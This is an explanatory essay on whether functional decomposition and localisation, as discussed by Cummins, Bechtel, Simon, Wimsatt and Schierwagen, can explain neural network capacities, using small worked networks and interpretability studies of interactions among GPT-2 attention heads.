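# Can functional decomposition explain capacities that arise from many simple parts working together?

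## Functional decomposition, and the networks it is asked to explain

Functional decomposition is a method of explaining a system's capacities, such as adding numbers or recognising faces. An investigator divides a capacity into simpler ones and shows how they combine to produce it. Engineers, biologists and psychologists have long used this method. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to artificial neural networks, computing systems that acquire their abilities by training on examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These networks have a great many small parts that work in much the same way, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far the method can explain what the networks do.

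Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that an expert can understand how an ordinary computer program works through a map of its subcomponents and their relations, but that such a map would be insufficient where the functional units are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as the neurons of a deep neural network are. Someone with the input and the network's internal settings can, at least in a smaller network, trace every neuron's response and work out how the network will classify a picture. But the trace does not explain why the network classifies pictures successfully, or how much each neuron contributes to the result. Creel also cites, by way of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, the vision scientist David Marr's description of the worst case, in which many processes solve a problem by acting at once and no description of their interaction is simpler than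 the interaction itself.

Creel's remark may mean that decomposition fails for networks, or only that neurons are the wrong pieces to divide them into. To decide between these readings, we need an account of what a functional decomposition has to achieve.

### Analysing a capacity

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave such an account in a 1983 book to describe how psychologists explain things. He returned to it in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* to oppose the view that explaining something means deriving it from a law of nature. Psychologists call their laws effects and treat them as things that need explaining. The McGurk effect, for example, is that people tend to hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be making. Citing the effect does not explain why somebody hears the wrong consonant, because the effect is that mishearing.

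On this account, psychologists mainly want to explain capacities. A capacity is a complex kind of disposition, and a disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water because, other things being equal, it would dissolve if someone put it there. The capacities to see depth, speak a language and multiply have the same conditional form, though the conditions and the behaviour can be hard to state. Multiplication is easy to specify because the system takes two numerals and returns a numeral for their product. Chess is harder because a good player might make any of several moves in a given position, and might choose differently on another day, so no single function from positions to moves amounts to playing well. Cummins concludes that, in practice, one can specify a chess function only by writing an algorithm that computes it,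 which leaves no independent statement of the capacity against which to judge rival explanations. A language model's capacity to summarise a report raises the same problem, since many different summaries would be good.

To analyse a capacity is to divide it into less problematic capacities which, when exercised in a suitably organised way, amount to exercising the original. Cummins calls the organisation a "program", meaning only that someone could write it down as a program or flow chart. The simplest example is an assembly line. The manufacturer breaks production into simple tasks that need no skill, and each station on the line can perform one or more of them. No station could make the product alone, but the line can, because production consists entirely of the stations exercising these capacities in a certain order.

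Cummins gives three measures of how much an analysis explains. It explains more if the capacities it ends with are less sophisticated than the one it began with, if they differ from it in kind, and if their organisation is complex. These measures rise together because a wider gap between the simple capacities and the complex one requires more complex organisation to bridge it. Dividing car-making into making the front half of a car and making the back half, for example, would explain little by any of the three measures.

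By the same measures, a neural network is a promising subject. Its units do only simple arithmetic, which is far less sophisticated than translating a sentence and different in kind, so an analysis of translation down to the level of the units would explain a great deal. Because the units are so simple, nearly all of the explanation would have to lie in how they are organised. A diagram of the units and their connections records that organisation but does not make clear how it produces translation, which is the shortfall Creel points to.

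### Dividing the capacity and dividing the system

The simpler capacities belong to parts of the system on an assembly line, but in other cases they belong to the whole system. Cummins gives the example of multiplying 27 by 32. A schoolchild multiplies 2 by 7 to get 14, writes the 4 and carries the 1, then multiplies 2 by 2 and adds the 1 to get 5, which makes 54. The child then multiplies 27 by 3 to get 81, writes it one place to the left so that it stands for 810, and adds the columns to get 864. The capacity to multiply large numbers is thus made up of capacities to multiply single digits, add, carry and keep columns straight. These are all capacities of the whole child, who has, as far as anyone knows, no component that multiplies 2 by 7.

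Functional analysis divides a capacity, while componential analysis divides the system that has it, so the parts they identify may not correspond. Cummins says that a computer's components typically have capacities that do not figure in the analysis of what the whole computer can do. If the same is true of neural networks, a good analysis of translation may not include the arithmetic of single units, and it would be no surprise that a map of the units is not enough to explain how a network translates.

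The psychologist Anthony Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, draws the same distinction in different terms. Atkinson calls dividing up a capacity "capacity analysis" and reserves "functional analysis" for dividing a system into components that psychologists identify by what they do, whatever they are made of. Even these functional components need not match physical ones. Scattered pieces of tissue may together perform one function, and one organ may perform several, as the tongue does in eating, tasting and talking. Atkinson also warns against assuming that each capacity of the whole system has its own component. People can recognise espresso machines, coffee cups and cakes, but there is abundant evidence that they do not have a separate perceptual system for each. By the same reasoning, a language model's ability to add is not evidence that it has a component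 for addition.

Dividing the capacity into other capacities still does not explain it completely. Cummins requires the analysis to end in capacities that we can explain by examining how the system realises them. For example, an engineer may analyse a logic circuit into AND gates, OR gates and inverters, and then show how transistors and resistors make up each gate. Without that last step, we have no reason to think that the analysis describes how this particular system works.

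The requirement matters because a single capacity can usually be analysed in several ways. Cummins gives the example of two devices that multiply, one using the column method taught in school and the other adding repeatedly. They return the same products, but the adding device takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the column device's time rises in steps with the number of digits in the multiplier. These timings are evidence of how each device works because they are by-products of its method, which nobody designed it to have. The evidence is fallible, since a third device could use the column method and delay its answers to imitate the adder. Cummins also cites a 1992 result by Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata that for any parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences) written in a certain programming language, one can construct a neural network that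 produces the same parses with its processing spread over many units. Matching outputs therefore do not show which analysis is correct, and investigators have to examine the system's internal workings.

### Localisation and mechanism

Researchers who look inside a system usually try to match functions to parts. In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe localisation as assigning responsibility for specific functions to specific structures. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) describes a path that this research often follows. Scientists first attribute a whole activity to a single component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. When new evidence shows that this account is too simple, they divide the activity among several components, as Carl Wernicke did for language in 1874.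 Later they often find feedback between the components and arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system. The components of such a system influence one another, but localisation requires only that they be independent enough for investigators to tell what each one does. This condition is similar to Herbert Simon's "near-decomposability", in which subsystems interact more strongly inside than with one another.

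Many philosophers of science fit decomposition and localisation into a general account of mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich reports a rough consensus that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon. A standard example is the strengthening of a connection between two nerve cells. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell and opens a channel there, but a magnesium ion blocks the channel until the receiving cell becomes active. The ion then leaves, calcium flows in, and a chain of reactions produces more receptors of another type, which strengthens the connection. A mechanistic explanation describes these parts, what they do and how they fit together.

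Povich follows a permissive view of parts, on which any set of structural properties counts as an entity if scientists can detect it robustly, even if it has no neat location or boundary. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply the same view to neural networks and allow the functionally relevant components to be structures spread over many units. Without this permissiveness, localisation would not be a serious option in networks. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf has objected that the boundaries of widely distributed mechanisms are harder to locate. An investigator who was completely free to choose scattered sets of units as parts could make almost any analysis look localised, so the view depends heavily on what counts as robust detection in practice.

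### Functional analyses as sketches of mechanisms

Cummins's multiplication example mentions no mechanism. Some philosophers infer that functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation that psychologists can pursue independently of neuroscience. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver reject this inference in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*. They hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, a description that omits some of the mechanism's structural aspects. Once scientists fill them in, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

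Their main reason, as Povich presents it, is that functions and structures constrain each other. Suppose a psychologist explains behaviour using a store of beliefs and a store of desires. Whatever plays these roles in the brain must be able to tell the two kinds of state apart and transform each in the appropriate way, which not every structure can do. The analysis therefore carries information about the mechanism, and on the view Povich favours, carrying such information makes an explanation mechanistic. Cummins's own position on constraint shifted. In his 1983 book, which Atkinson quotes, the analysis of 27 × 32 seems to put "no constraints at all" on how the system is divided, but in the later paper Cummins writes of "very indirect constraints".

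Weiskopf objects that a functional analysis can be complete as it stands. If it needed details from the level below, those details would need details from the level below them, and so on without end. If it lacks only details at its own level, further functional analysis can supply them. Povich replies that identifying what fills a functional role is not a step down to a lower level. Povich also argues that it increases explanatory power, because someone who knows what fills the role can answer more questions about what would happen under changed conditions and has more ways to intervene. Povich adds that a defender of mechanisms can accept some functional analyses as complete, provided that the concepts in those analyses pick out features of a mechanism.

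Saul Sternberg's 1969 experiment, described in Rumana's *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (2025), gives the objectors a good example. Sternberg showed participants a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number, and asked whether the test number had been on the list. They took equally long whether it had been there or not. If they had stopped at the first match, they would have answered faster when there was one, so they must have checked the entire list before answering. This explains the equal times without mentioning any part of the brain. Rumana concedes that the sketch argument fails for contrastive explanations like this one, which explain why one thing happened rather than another, and for explanations of general types of behaviour. Rumana argues that it holds for full explanations of individual pieces of behaviour, but only if the tasks that people perform are nothing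 over and above what their mechanisms do.

The dispute over labels matters less for neural networks than for psychology, because both sides want the analysis to be true of the system, and Cummins already requires this in his condition on where analysis must end. Psychologists often have a plausible functional analysis but lack the structural detail. Researchers who study a trained network have the opposite problem, because they can read every number in it but lack the functional analysis.

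### Explaining and predicting

Explaining how a system works is different from predicting what it will do, and either can be done without the other. For centuries sailors predicted the tides from tables. Newton explained the tides by the moon's gravity, but Cummins notes that this did not improve the predictions, which people still make from tables. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, an example Povich takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Ptolemy's models trace the planets' paths across the night sky but, as Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain*, do not explain why the planets move as they do.

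We can also explain some things whose behaviour we cannot predict. Physicists understand the forces on a falling leaf, but nobody could forecast its path. Cummins adds the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules. Someone who has the table can explain everything the machine can do, but may be unable to predict its next move without knowing its initial state.

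Like the tides, a trained neural network can be predicted without being explained. Anyone with the weights and a computer can calculate its output exactly, but Creel argues that this leaves the capacity unexplained. So a proposed explanation deserves little credit just for reproducing a network's outputs on familiar inputs, because a copy of the network would do that perfectly.

Explanation can still improve prediction when it is impossible to run the system on every input. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and to anticipate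 in new images.

### What a neural network consists of

The units of a neural network, also called neurons, are its simplest working parts. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed simple function to the sum. In the perceptron, an early design that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, the output was 1 if the weighted sum exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Many later networks use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

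ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Designers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer serve as the inputs to the next. A layer's activations, written as a list, form a vector. The fixed function is simple, but without it many layers could compute no more than a single layer of weighted sums can.

A network of three units can compute the distance between two numbers, a and b. The first unit has weights 1 and −1 and outputs ReLU(a − b), which is how much a exceeds b, or 0 if it doesn't. The second has weights −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(b − a), which is how much b exceeds a, or 0 if it doesn't. The third adds these two activations. For the inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0, and the sum is 2. For 3 and 5, they are 0 and 2, and the sum is again 2. Neither of the first two units can compute the distance alone. Each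 part of the capacity's analysis corresponds to one unit, so this is a correct functional decomposition with complete localisation. By Cummins's measures it explains little, because the parts are hardly simpler than the whole and the organisation is a single addition.

In networks of practical interest, programmers choose the number of layers and units, how they connect, which function the units apply, and the learning procedure. Training then sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct response, and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over a very large number of examples. No step assigns a job to a unit. Kästner and Crook stress that the structure that needs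 explaining is the one that emerges from training, not the architecture the programmers specified beforehand.

A network that must choose among alternatives outputs one raw score for each, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Researchers often measure a part's influence on a decision by how much it shifts the logits.

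Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token's position a vector. This vector passes through all the layers of the model, and each layer adds something to it, so that it becomes a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. A typical layer contains two kinds of component:

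- Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head calculates how relevant each earlier position is, forms an average of information from those positions weighted by relevance, and adds the result to the stream. In the sentence "Mary thanked John because he had helped her", a head might bring information about "Mary" to the position of "her".
- An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It feeds the vector through a large set of units of the kind described above, though often with a smoother function than ReLU, and adds the result to the stream.

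After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine how likely each token is to come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a total of 36,864 MLP units. Current models are far larger. Every component adds its output to the same running total, but that output depends on what earlier components have added.

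A transformer is therefore already divided into layers, heads, units and individual weights, but these may not be the parts that a functional analysis needs. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, observes that single neurons are often poorly suited to human interpretation, because a neuron's arithmetic alone does not show what it contributes to the network's behaviour. Researchers have also looked for other parts for this reason, including features (properties of the input that a network represents) and circuits (subsets of the network that carry out a particular task).

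### Ablation

To find out what a part does, researchers often remove it and observe what the system can no longer do. This is called ablation, and neurologists have long drawn similar inferences from brain injuries. In a network, researchers remove a part by replacing its activation with another value while leaving everything else in place. The replacement may be zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input.

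The choice of replacement value affects the result, as the distance network shows. If a researcher sets the first unit, which outputs ReLU(a − b), to zero, the network returns 0 instead of 2 for the inputs 5 and 3, but it still returns the correct 2 for 3 and 5. The researcher would rightly conclude that this unit handles the cases in which a is larger. If the researcher instead sets the unit to its average activation over these two pairs, which is 1, the network returns 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second. Both answers are wrong, so the unit seems to matter for every input. The results differ because zero happens to be the unit's normal output when b is larger, and the average is not.

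Redundancy creates a different problem. If two attention heads supply the same information and either would suffice, ablating one changes nothing. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters, because their role shows up only when both are removed together.

A selective loss also does not prove that a separate part was responsible for the lost ability. In a double dissociation, damage in one patient destroys one ability and spares another, while damage in a second patient does the opposite. Neuropsychologists have often inferred from this pattern that the two abilities depend on separate processing pathways. In 1996, David Plaut and colleagues produced double dissociations by damaging single neural networks. Bechtel therefore accepts that the pattern alone does not establish totally separate pathways, but he argues that such networks produce it because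 their regions do different work. On that reading, the experiment is evidence against isolated parts but is compatible with a weaker division of labour.

Ablation also tests only one direction of dependence. On Craver's criterion, which Povich summarises, a part belongs to a mechanism if manipulating the part changes the behaviour of the whole and manipulating the whole changes the behaviour of the part. In a network, recording how a unit's activation varies with the task can supply evidence of the second dependence. Kästner and Crook describe a further check, recomposition, in which researchers rebuild a function from the parts they have identified and see whether it behaves like the original.

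### Capacities that nobody has analysed

Before neural networks became common, programmers who wanted a machine to perform a task had to analyse the task first, at least in their minds. Cummins remarks that nobody can write a program that computes bids in bridge without knowing how to compute them.

Training removes this precondition. Researchers can give a network a capacity they have no idea how to analyse by training it on a sufficiently representative set of inputs, each paired with its correct response. They must still decide what counts as an input and a correct response, so the capacity is still difficult to specify. After training, Cummins writes, they "may still have little if any idea how it does the task". Cummins nevertheless thought they were better placed than people who study the living brain, because an artificial network is much easier to study. A researcher can record every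 activation in it, ablate any part, and put the part back.

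## Linear decomposition: wholes as sums of their parts

Ablating parts one at a time is most informative when their effects add up. If removing one part lowers a system's performance by 3 points, removing another lowers it by 5, and the two act independently, then removing both lowers it by 8. A researcher could measure each part once and know how the system would perform with any selection of them. Such a system has a linear decomposition, meaning that its performance is the sum of its parts' independent contributions.

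To state this exactly, let V(S) stand for how well the system performs when only the parts in the set S are present. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this notation to neural networks, with units as the parts and a measure such as accuracy as the performance. V(∅), the performance with no parts present, is the baseline. The decomposition is linear if each part i has a fixed contribution cᵢ such that, for every set S,

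V(S) = V(∅) + the sum of cᵢ over all parts i in S.

The condition must hold for every set of parts, so in a linear decomposition the same numbers must predict the performance of the complete system and of every incomplete version. It is always possible to match the complete system alone, for instance by giving each part an equal share of the credit.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's notion of near-decomposability is less demanding. It has two conditions:

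1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem's behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls and two rooms separated by a wall that insulates well. A thin partition divides each room into two cubicles of equal size. The cubicles in the first room start at 26 and 14 degrees, and those in the second at 12 and 8. Within hours the first room settles near 20 degrees and the second near 10, with hardly any effect on each other. Over several days both rooms drift towards 15. To predict this slow drift we need only one thermometer per room, because a room affects its neighbour only through its average temperature. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, represented such a system as a set of independent subsystems plus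 an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

Near-decomposability allows an investigator to study the rooms separately for a while. Heat passes quickly between the cubicles within a room, so they are not independent, but near-decomposability does not require them to be.

Simon expected most complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable, and argued for this with a parable that Povich and Craver retell in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*. Two watchmakers are often interrupted. Tempus has to hold every part in place until the watch is finished, and loses all the work at each interruption. Hora first builds stable components and then joins them, so he loses only the component in hand, and his business thrives. But Povich and Craver say that some mechanisms have no such intermediate components. Their example is a regular network of simple nodes, where nothing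 nearly decomposable lies between the behaviour of the whole and the activities of single nodes. A neural network could turn out to be such a mechanism.

### Aggregates

The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, set out much stricter conditions for a property of a whole to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties:

- Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
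- Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping its parts leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts do not cooperate or inhibit one another in producing the property.

Very few properties meet these conditions. Of the examples Wimsatt tabulates, only mass is a true aggregate. Volume fails because salt and water take up less space after the salt dissolves than they did separately. The oxygen-carrying capacity of haemoglobin fails the last condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than four separate units would.

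Whether a property passes also depends on how the investigator divides the system. A row of amplifiers can be divided into individual amplifiers, but a random cut through a resistor would leave pieces that no longer work like the original. Wimsatt warns that scientists look for divisions under which a system seems to be an aggregate, come to regard them as natural, and forget the special conditions that made the divisions work.

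The amplifiers also show that an aggregate in Wimsatt's sense need not be a literal sum. In a chain of ideal amplifiers, the total amplification is the product of the individual amplifications, whatever their order. Wimsatt counts this property as an aggregate because the logarithms of the amplifications add, as on the decibel scale. Povich and Craver use the term more narrowly, for properties that are literally sums and change in proportion as parts are added or removed.

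Wimsatt took the contrast between aggregates and other systems from the biologist Richard Levins, who divided systems into three types. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as an average. In a composed system, such as a circuit, the wiring matters too, but an engineer can still learn everything about each part by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be unclear what the relevant parts even are. Explaining a composed system by taking it apart poses no special difficulty, even though the system is not a sum of its parts.

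### Schierwagen's formal version

The computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, tried to write down what researchers assume when they explain the brain by decomposition. The formalism begins with Cummins's functional analysis. To say that a system X has a certain capacity is to assert a property P of it, and the analysis replaces P with a list of simpler properties that are each necessary and jointly sufficient. Localisation then assigns each simpler property to a component of X:

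P(X) = P₁(X₁) ∧ P₂(X₂) ∧ … ∧ Pₘ(Xₘ),

where ∧ means "and". The components must be context-independent, which means that each has its property regardless of the other components and of the system's surroundings.

Schierwagen holds that systems of this kind obey an analogue of the additivity principle for linear systems in engineering: the function of the whole is a linear combination of the functions of its modules. For a system that computes something, the analogue is a weighted sum of simple "basis" functions of the input x:

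y = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

Schierwagen places integrated systems at the opposite extreme. In these systems, strong nonlinear interactions make the state of almost any subsystem depend on the states of most others. Schierwagen writes that for such systems "we must accept that decompositional analysis is not applicable", and concludes that, since the brain is one of them, attempts to understand it by decomposition must fail.

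The first formula leaves out the order in which the simpler capacities are used, which Cummins's account requires. A child may have all the simpler capacities needed to multiply 27 by 32 but still be unable to do it, because the child doesn't know what order to use them in. Every statement in the formula would be true of that child. Schierwagen does list the order of the steps as part of a functional analysis, but the formula only joins statements with "and", which doesn't specify an order.

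A conjunction also does not behave like a sum. Suppose a capacity needs two parts, and a system scores 1 if it has the capacity and 0 if it does not. The system scores 1 with both parts and 0 otherwise. Each part contributes 0 on its own, so adding their separate contributions would give 0, not 1. The only important thing the conjunction and the weighted sum share is that an investigator can establish each item without looking at the others.

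### Four meanings of "linear"

Schierwagen notes that people often call a system linear if it divides into independent modules, and nonlinear if it does not. But the word has at least four meanings in discussions of neural networks:

- **Parts in a chain.** Each part passes its output to the next, as on an assembly line.
- **Additive contributions.** The performance of the whole is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each part. This is the meaning in "linear decomposition".
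- **Features as directions.** A network represents a property of its input as a direction in the space of activations.
- **Linear equations.** The response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each, and doubling an input doubles the response.

A system can be linear in one of these ways without being linear in the others. For example, suppose a chain has two ideal amplifiers, one that doubles a signal and one that triples it. Each obeys a linear equation, and so does the chain, which multiplies any signal by 6. But their contributions do not add. With both amplifiers bypassed, the chain multiplies the signal by 1. Including only the first raises this factor to 2, an increase of 1, and including only the second raises it to 3, an increase of 2. Adding both increases to the baseline gives 4, not 6.

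The network that computes the distance between two numbers is the reverse case. Its first two units work in parallel, and their contributions to the output add exactly, but neither unit is linear because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Representing features as directions doesn't determine whether a decomposition is linear, since later layers can process those directions nonlinearly, for example with a ReLU. A transformer's residual stream is a sum, but it isn't a linear decomposition either, because its terms depend on one another.

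### Counting interactions

When separate contributions fail to account for the performance of the whole, the remainder is interaction. For two parts a and b, it is

I(a, b) = V(a, b) − V(a) − V(b) + V(∅).

For the amplifiers this gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, exactly what was missing from the sum. With three parts there are three such pairs, and there may be a further effect that appears only when all three parts are present. In general, for a system with the full set of parts N,

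V(N) = V(∅) + the sum of cᵢ over single parts + the sum of I(T) over all sets T of two or more parts.

Here cᵢ is what part i alone adds to the baseline, and I(T) is what remains of V(T) after subtracting the baseline and the terms for every smaller set within T. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) applies the formula to a network's inputs and credits the formula's proof to John Harsanyi's 1963 work in game theory.

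The formula holds for any system, because each interaction is defined as whatever makes the total come out right. Being able to write it down is therefore no evidence that a system is easy to decompose. Systems differ in how many of the terms matter. For n parts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms besides the baseline. That is 3 terms for two parts, 1,023 for ten, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. If the decomposition is linear, all the interactions are zero and only n of these terms remain.

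Simon illustrated the value of independence with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one by one in about 500 attempts on average.

### The exclusive-or network

The exclusive-or function is the standard small example of a task that requires interaction. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this, even with a threshold. For any such sum, the values for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the values for (0,1) and (1,0). But with a threshold of 0.5, the first two values would each have to be at most 0.5 and the other two above 0.5, which would make the first total smaller than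 the second.

Two units are enough to solve the task:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

The network's answer is 1 if its output is above 0.5. The table shows its answers when one or both units are missing, with a missing unit's activation set to 0.

| Units present | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Correct out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
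| h1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| h2 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The baseline is 2 correct answers. Alone, h1 contributes +1 and h2 contributes 0, and the interaction is 4 − 3 − 2 + 2 = +1. A researcher who added each unit separately to the empty network would conclude that h2 contributes nothing. A researcher who removed each unit separately from the complete network would find that it loses one correct answer without h2 and two without h1. These losses add up to 3, although the two units together add only 2 correct answers to the baseline.

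The size of the interaction also depends on what the researcher measures. The interaction appears only when the researcher counts correct answers. The output before the threshold is h1 − 2·h2, so the units' contributions to it add exactly. This output is Schierwagen's weighted sum, with h1 and h2 as the basis functions and 1 and −2 as the weights. For the input (1,1), h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −2.

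The contributions can be made to add up by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be put in. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* uses this average, called the Shapley value, to credit the units of a network. Here h1 adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5, while h2 adds 0 if first and 1 if second, so its value is 0.5. The two values sum to the correct total of 2, but they do not predict what either unit does alone, so they divide the credit without giving a linear decomposition.

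The same is true of a more detailed method in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026). The method gradually raises a network's input from a baseline to its actual value and adds up how much of the resulting change in output travels along each path of connections. The path contributions always sum exactly to the total change, however nonlinear the network is. For the exclusive-or network with both inputs on and a baseline of zero, x1 contributes +1 through h1 and −1 through h2, for a total of 0. If x2 is off, the path from x1 through h2 contributes 0 instead of −1, because h2 never becomes active. A path's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the input, even though the sum is always exact.

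Tracing paths can nevertheless reveal contributions that are not visible in the total. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3", because the large positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 onward paths nearly cancelled.

### What interaction rules out

Half of the exclusive-or network's improvement over its baseline comes from interaction, yet the network has a straightforward functional decomposition. The first unit, h1, counts how many inputs are on, the second, h2, detects when both are on, and the output subtracts twice h2 from h1. Each step is simpler than the exclusive-or function and belongs to an identifiable part. The decomposition also explains the table: h2 can improve the score only when h1 is present, because h2 corrects the one error h1 makes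 alone, on (1,1). Functional decomposition can therefore apply despite strong nonlinear interaction, so Schierwagen's inference fails as it stands.

Schierwagen could reply that h1 and h2 never affect each other, whereas the parts of an integrated system do. In Levins's terms the network is merely composed, and Schierwagen accepts that composed systems cause no serious problems. But this reply changes the meaning of "interaction" from effects that do not add to parts that influence one another, and a system can have either without the other. In the exclusive-or network, h1 and h2 do not influence each other, but their effects on the score do not add. The cubicles in Simon's building influence each other constantly, but heat flow there obeys linear equations, so warming two cubicles together raises the temperature of a third by exactly the sum of the increases that warming each alone would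 cause. A holist who claims that mutual influence defeats decomposition therefore cannot rely on nonlinearity and needs a separate argument.

Context-independence is similarly ambiguous. The rule h2 follows doesn't depend on h1, and an investigator can learn it by studying h2 alone, but h2's contribution to the score does depend on h1. A functional decomposition must specify what each part does and how the parts combine, but the parts' contributions can vary with context.

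A narrower version of Schierwagen's claim still holds, namely that investigators cannot study the parts of such a system one at a time and then add up the results. Someone who did this with the exclusive-or network would predict 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 correct answers and would have no reason to keep h2.

### The cost of interactions in real networks

Language models contain many parts like h2. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions among the attention heads of GPT-2 small as the model completed sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They scored it by the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus that of the wrong one. They ran the model on each prompt and on an altered version in which no name occurs twice, then tested each head in two ways. They inserted its original activation into the altered run, which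 is like adding a unit to an empty network, and its altered activation into the original run, which is like removing a unit from a complete one.

If contributions simply added, the two tests would agree. One head that copies the right name to the output contributed 2.575 when restored alone but only 0.294 in the intact model, so the interaction was −2.281. Like h2, heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They contributed almost nothing when restored alone but mattered in the intact model, because other heads use what they detect.

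The two tests disagree more when the prompt changes more. When the researchers only changed a word from singular to plural, the tests' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the altered names it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly over the range of the change. Most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short enough range, but as Wimsatt warns, that does not make them linear overall. An experiment with very similar prompts can therefore make a model look much more additive than it is.

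Interactions among groups of heads can also be large. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating those 26 lowered the score by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, ablating all 144 would lower the score by 6.19. It actually fell by 3.68, less than when the circuit alone was ablated. The other heads help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

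The redundancy that hides parts from one-at-a-time ablation is also a form of interaction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads that write the name in the same task. The score fell only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Ablating the three together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

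There are too many interactions between heads to measure them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that exact methods are intractable for current models. But a researcher with a specific question may not need every term. Gong and colleagues measured each remaining head's effect before and after removing the three main heads. The change equals the sum of the interactions of every order that link the head to those three, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidate heads. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew recovered the known backup heads far better than any score from the intact model. This method only works if the researcher already knows which heads to remove.

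Most of the possible interactions may also be negligible. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examines how combinations of input words affect a language model's output. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, there are at least 2²⁵⁶ possible terms, but about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full fitted description. An earlier method needed about 20,000 model runs to learn interactions among up to five of 100 input features, and ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many. The researchers also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on a question-answering test. Accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than a purely additive model did.

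## What it means for a capacity to emerge from many parts

People often say that a capacity emerges when it depends on many interacting parts. Povich and Craver distinguish three meanings of "emerge", and only one of them justifies the conclusion some people draw, that no study of the parts could explain the capacity.

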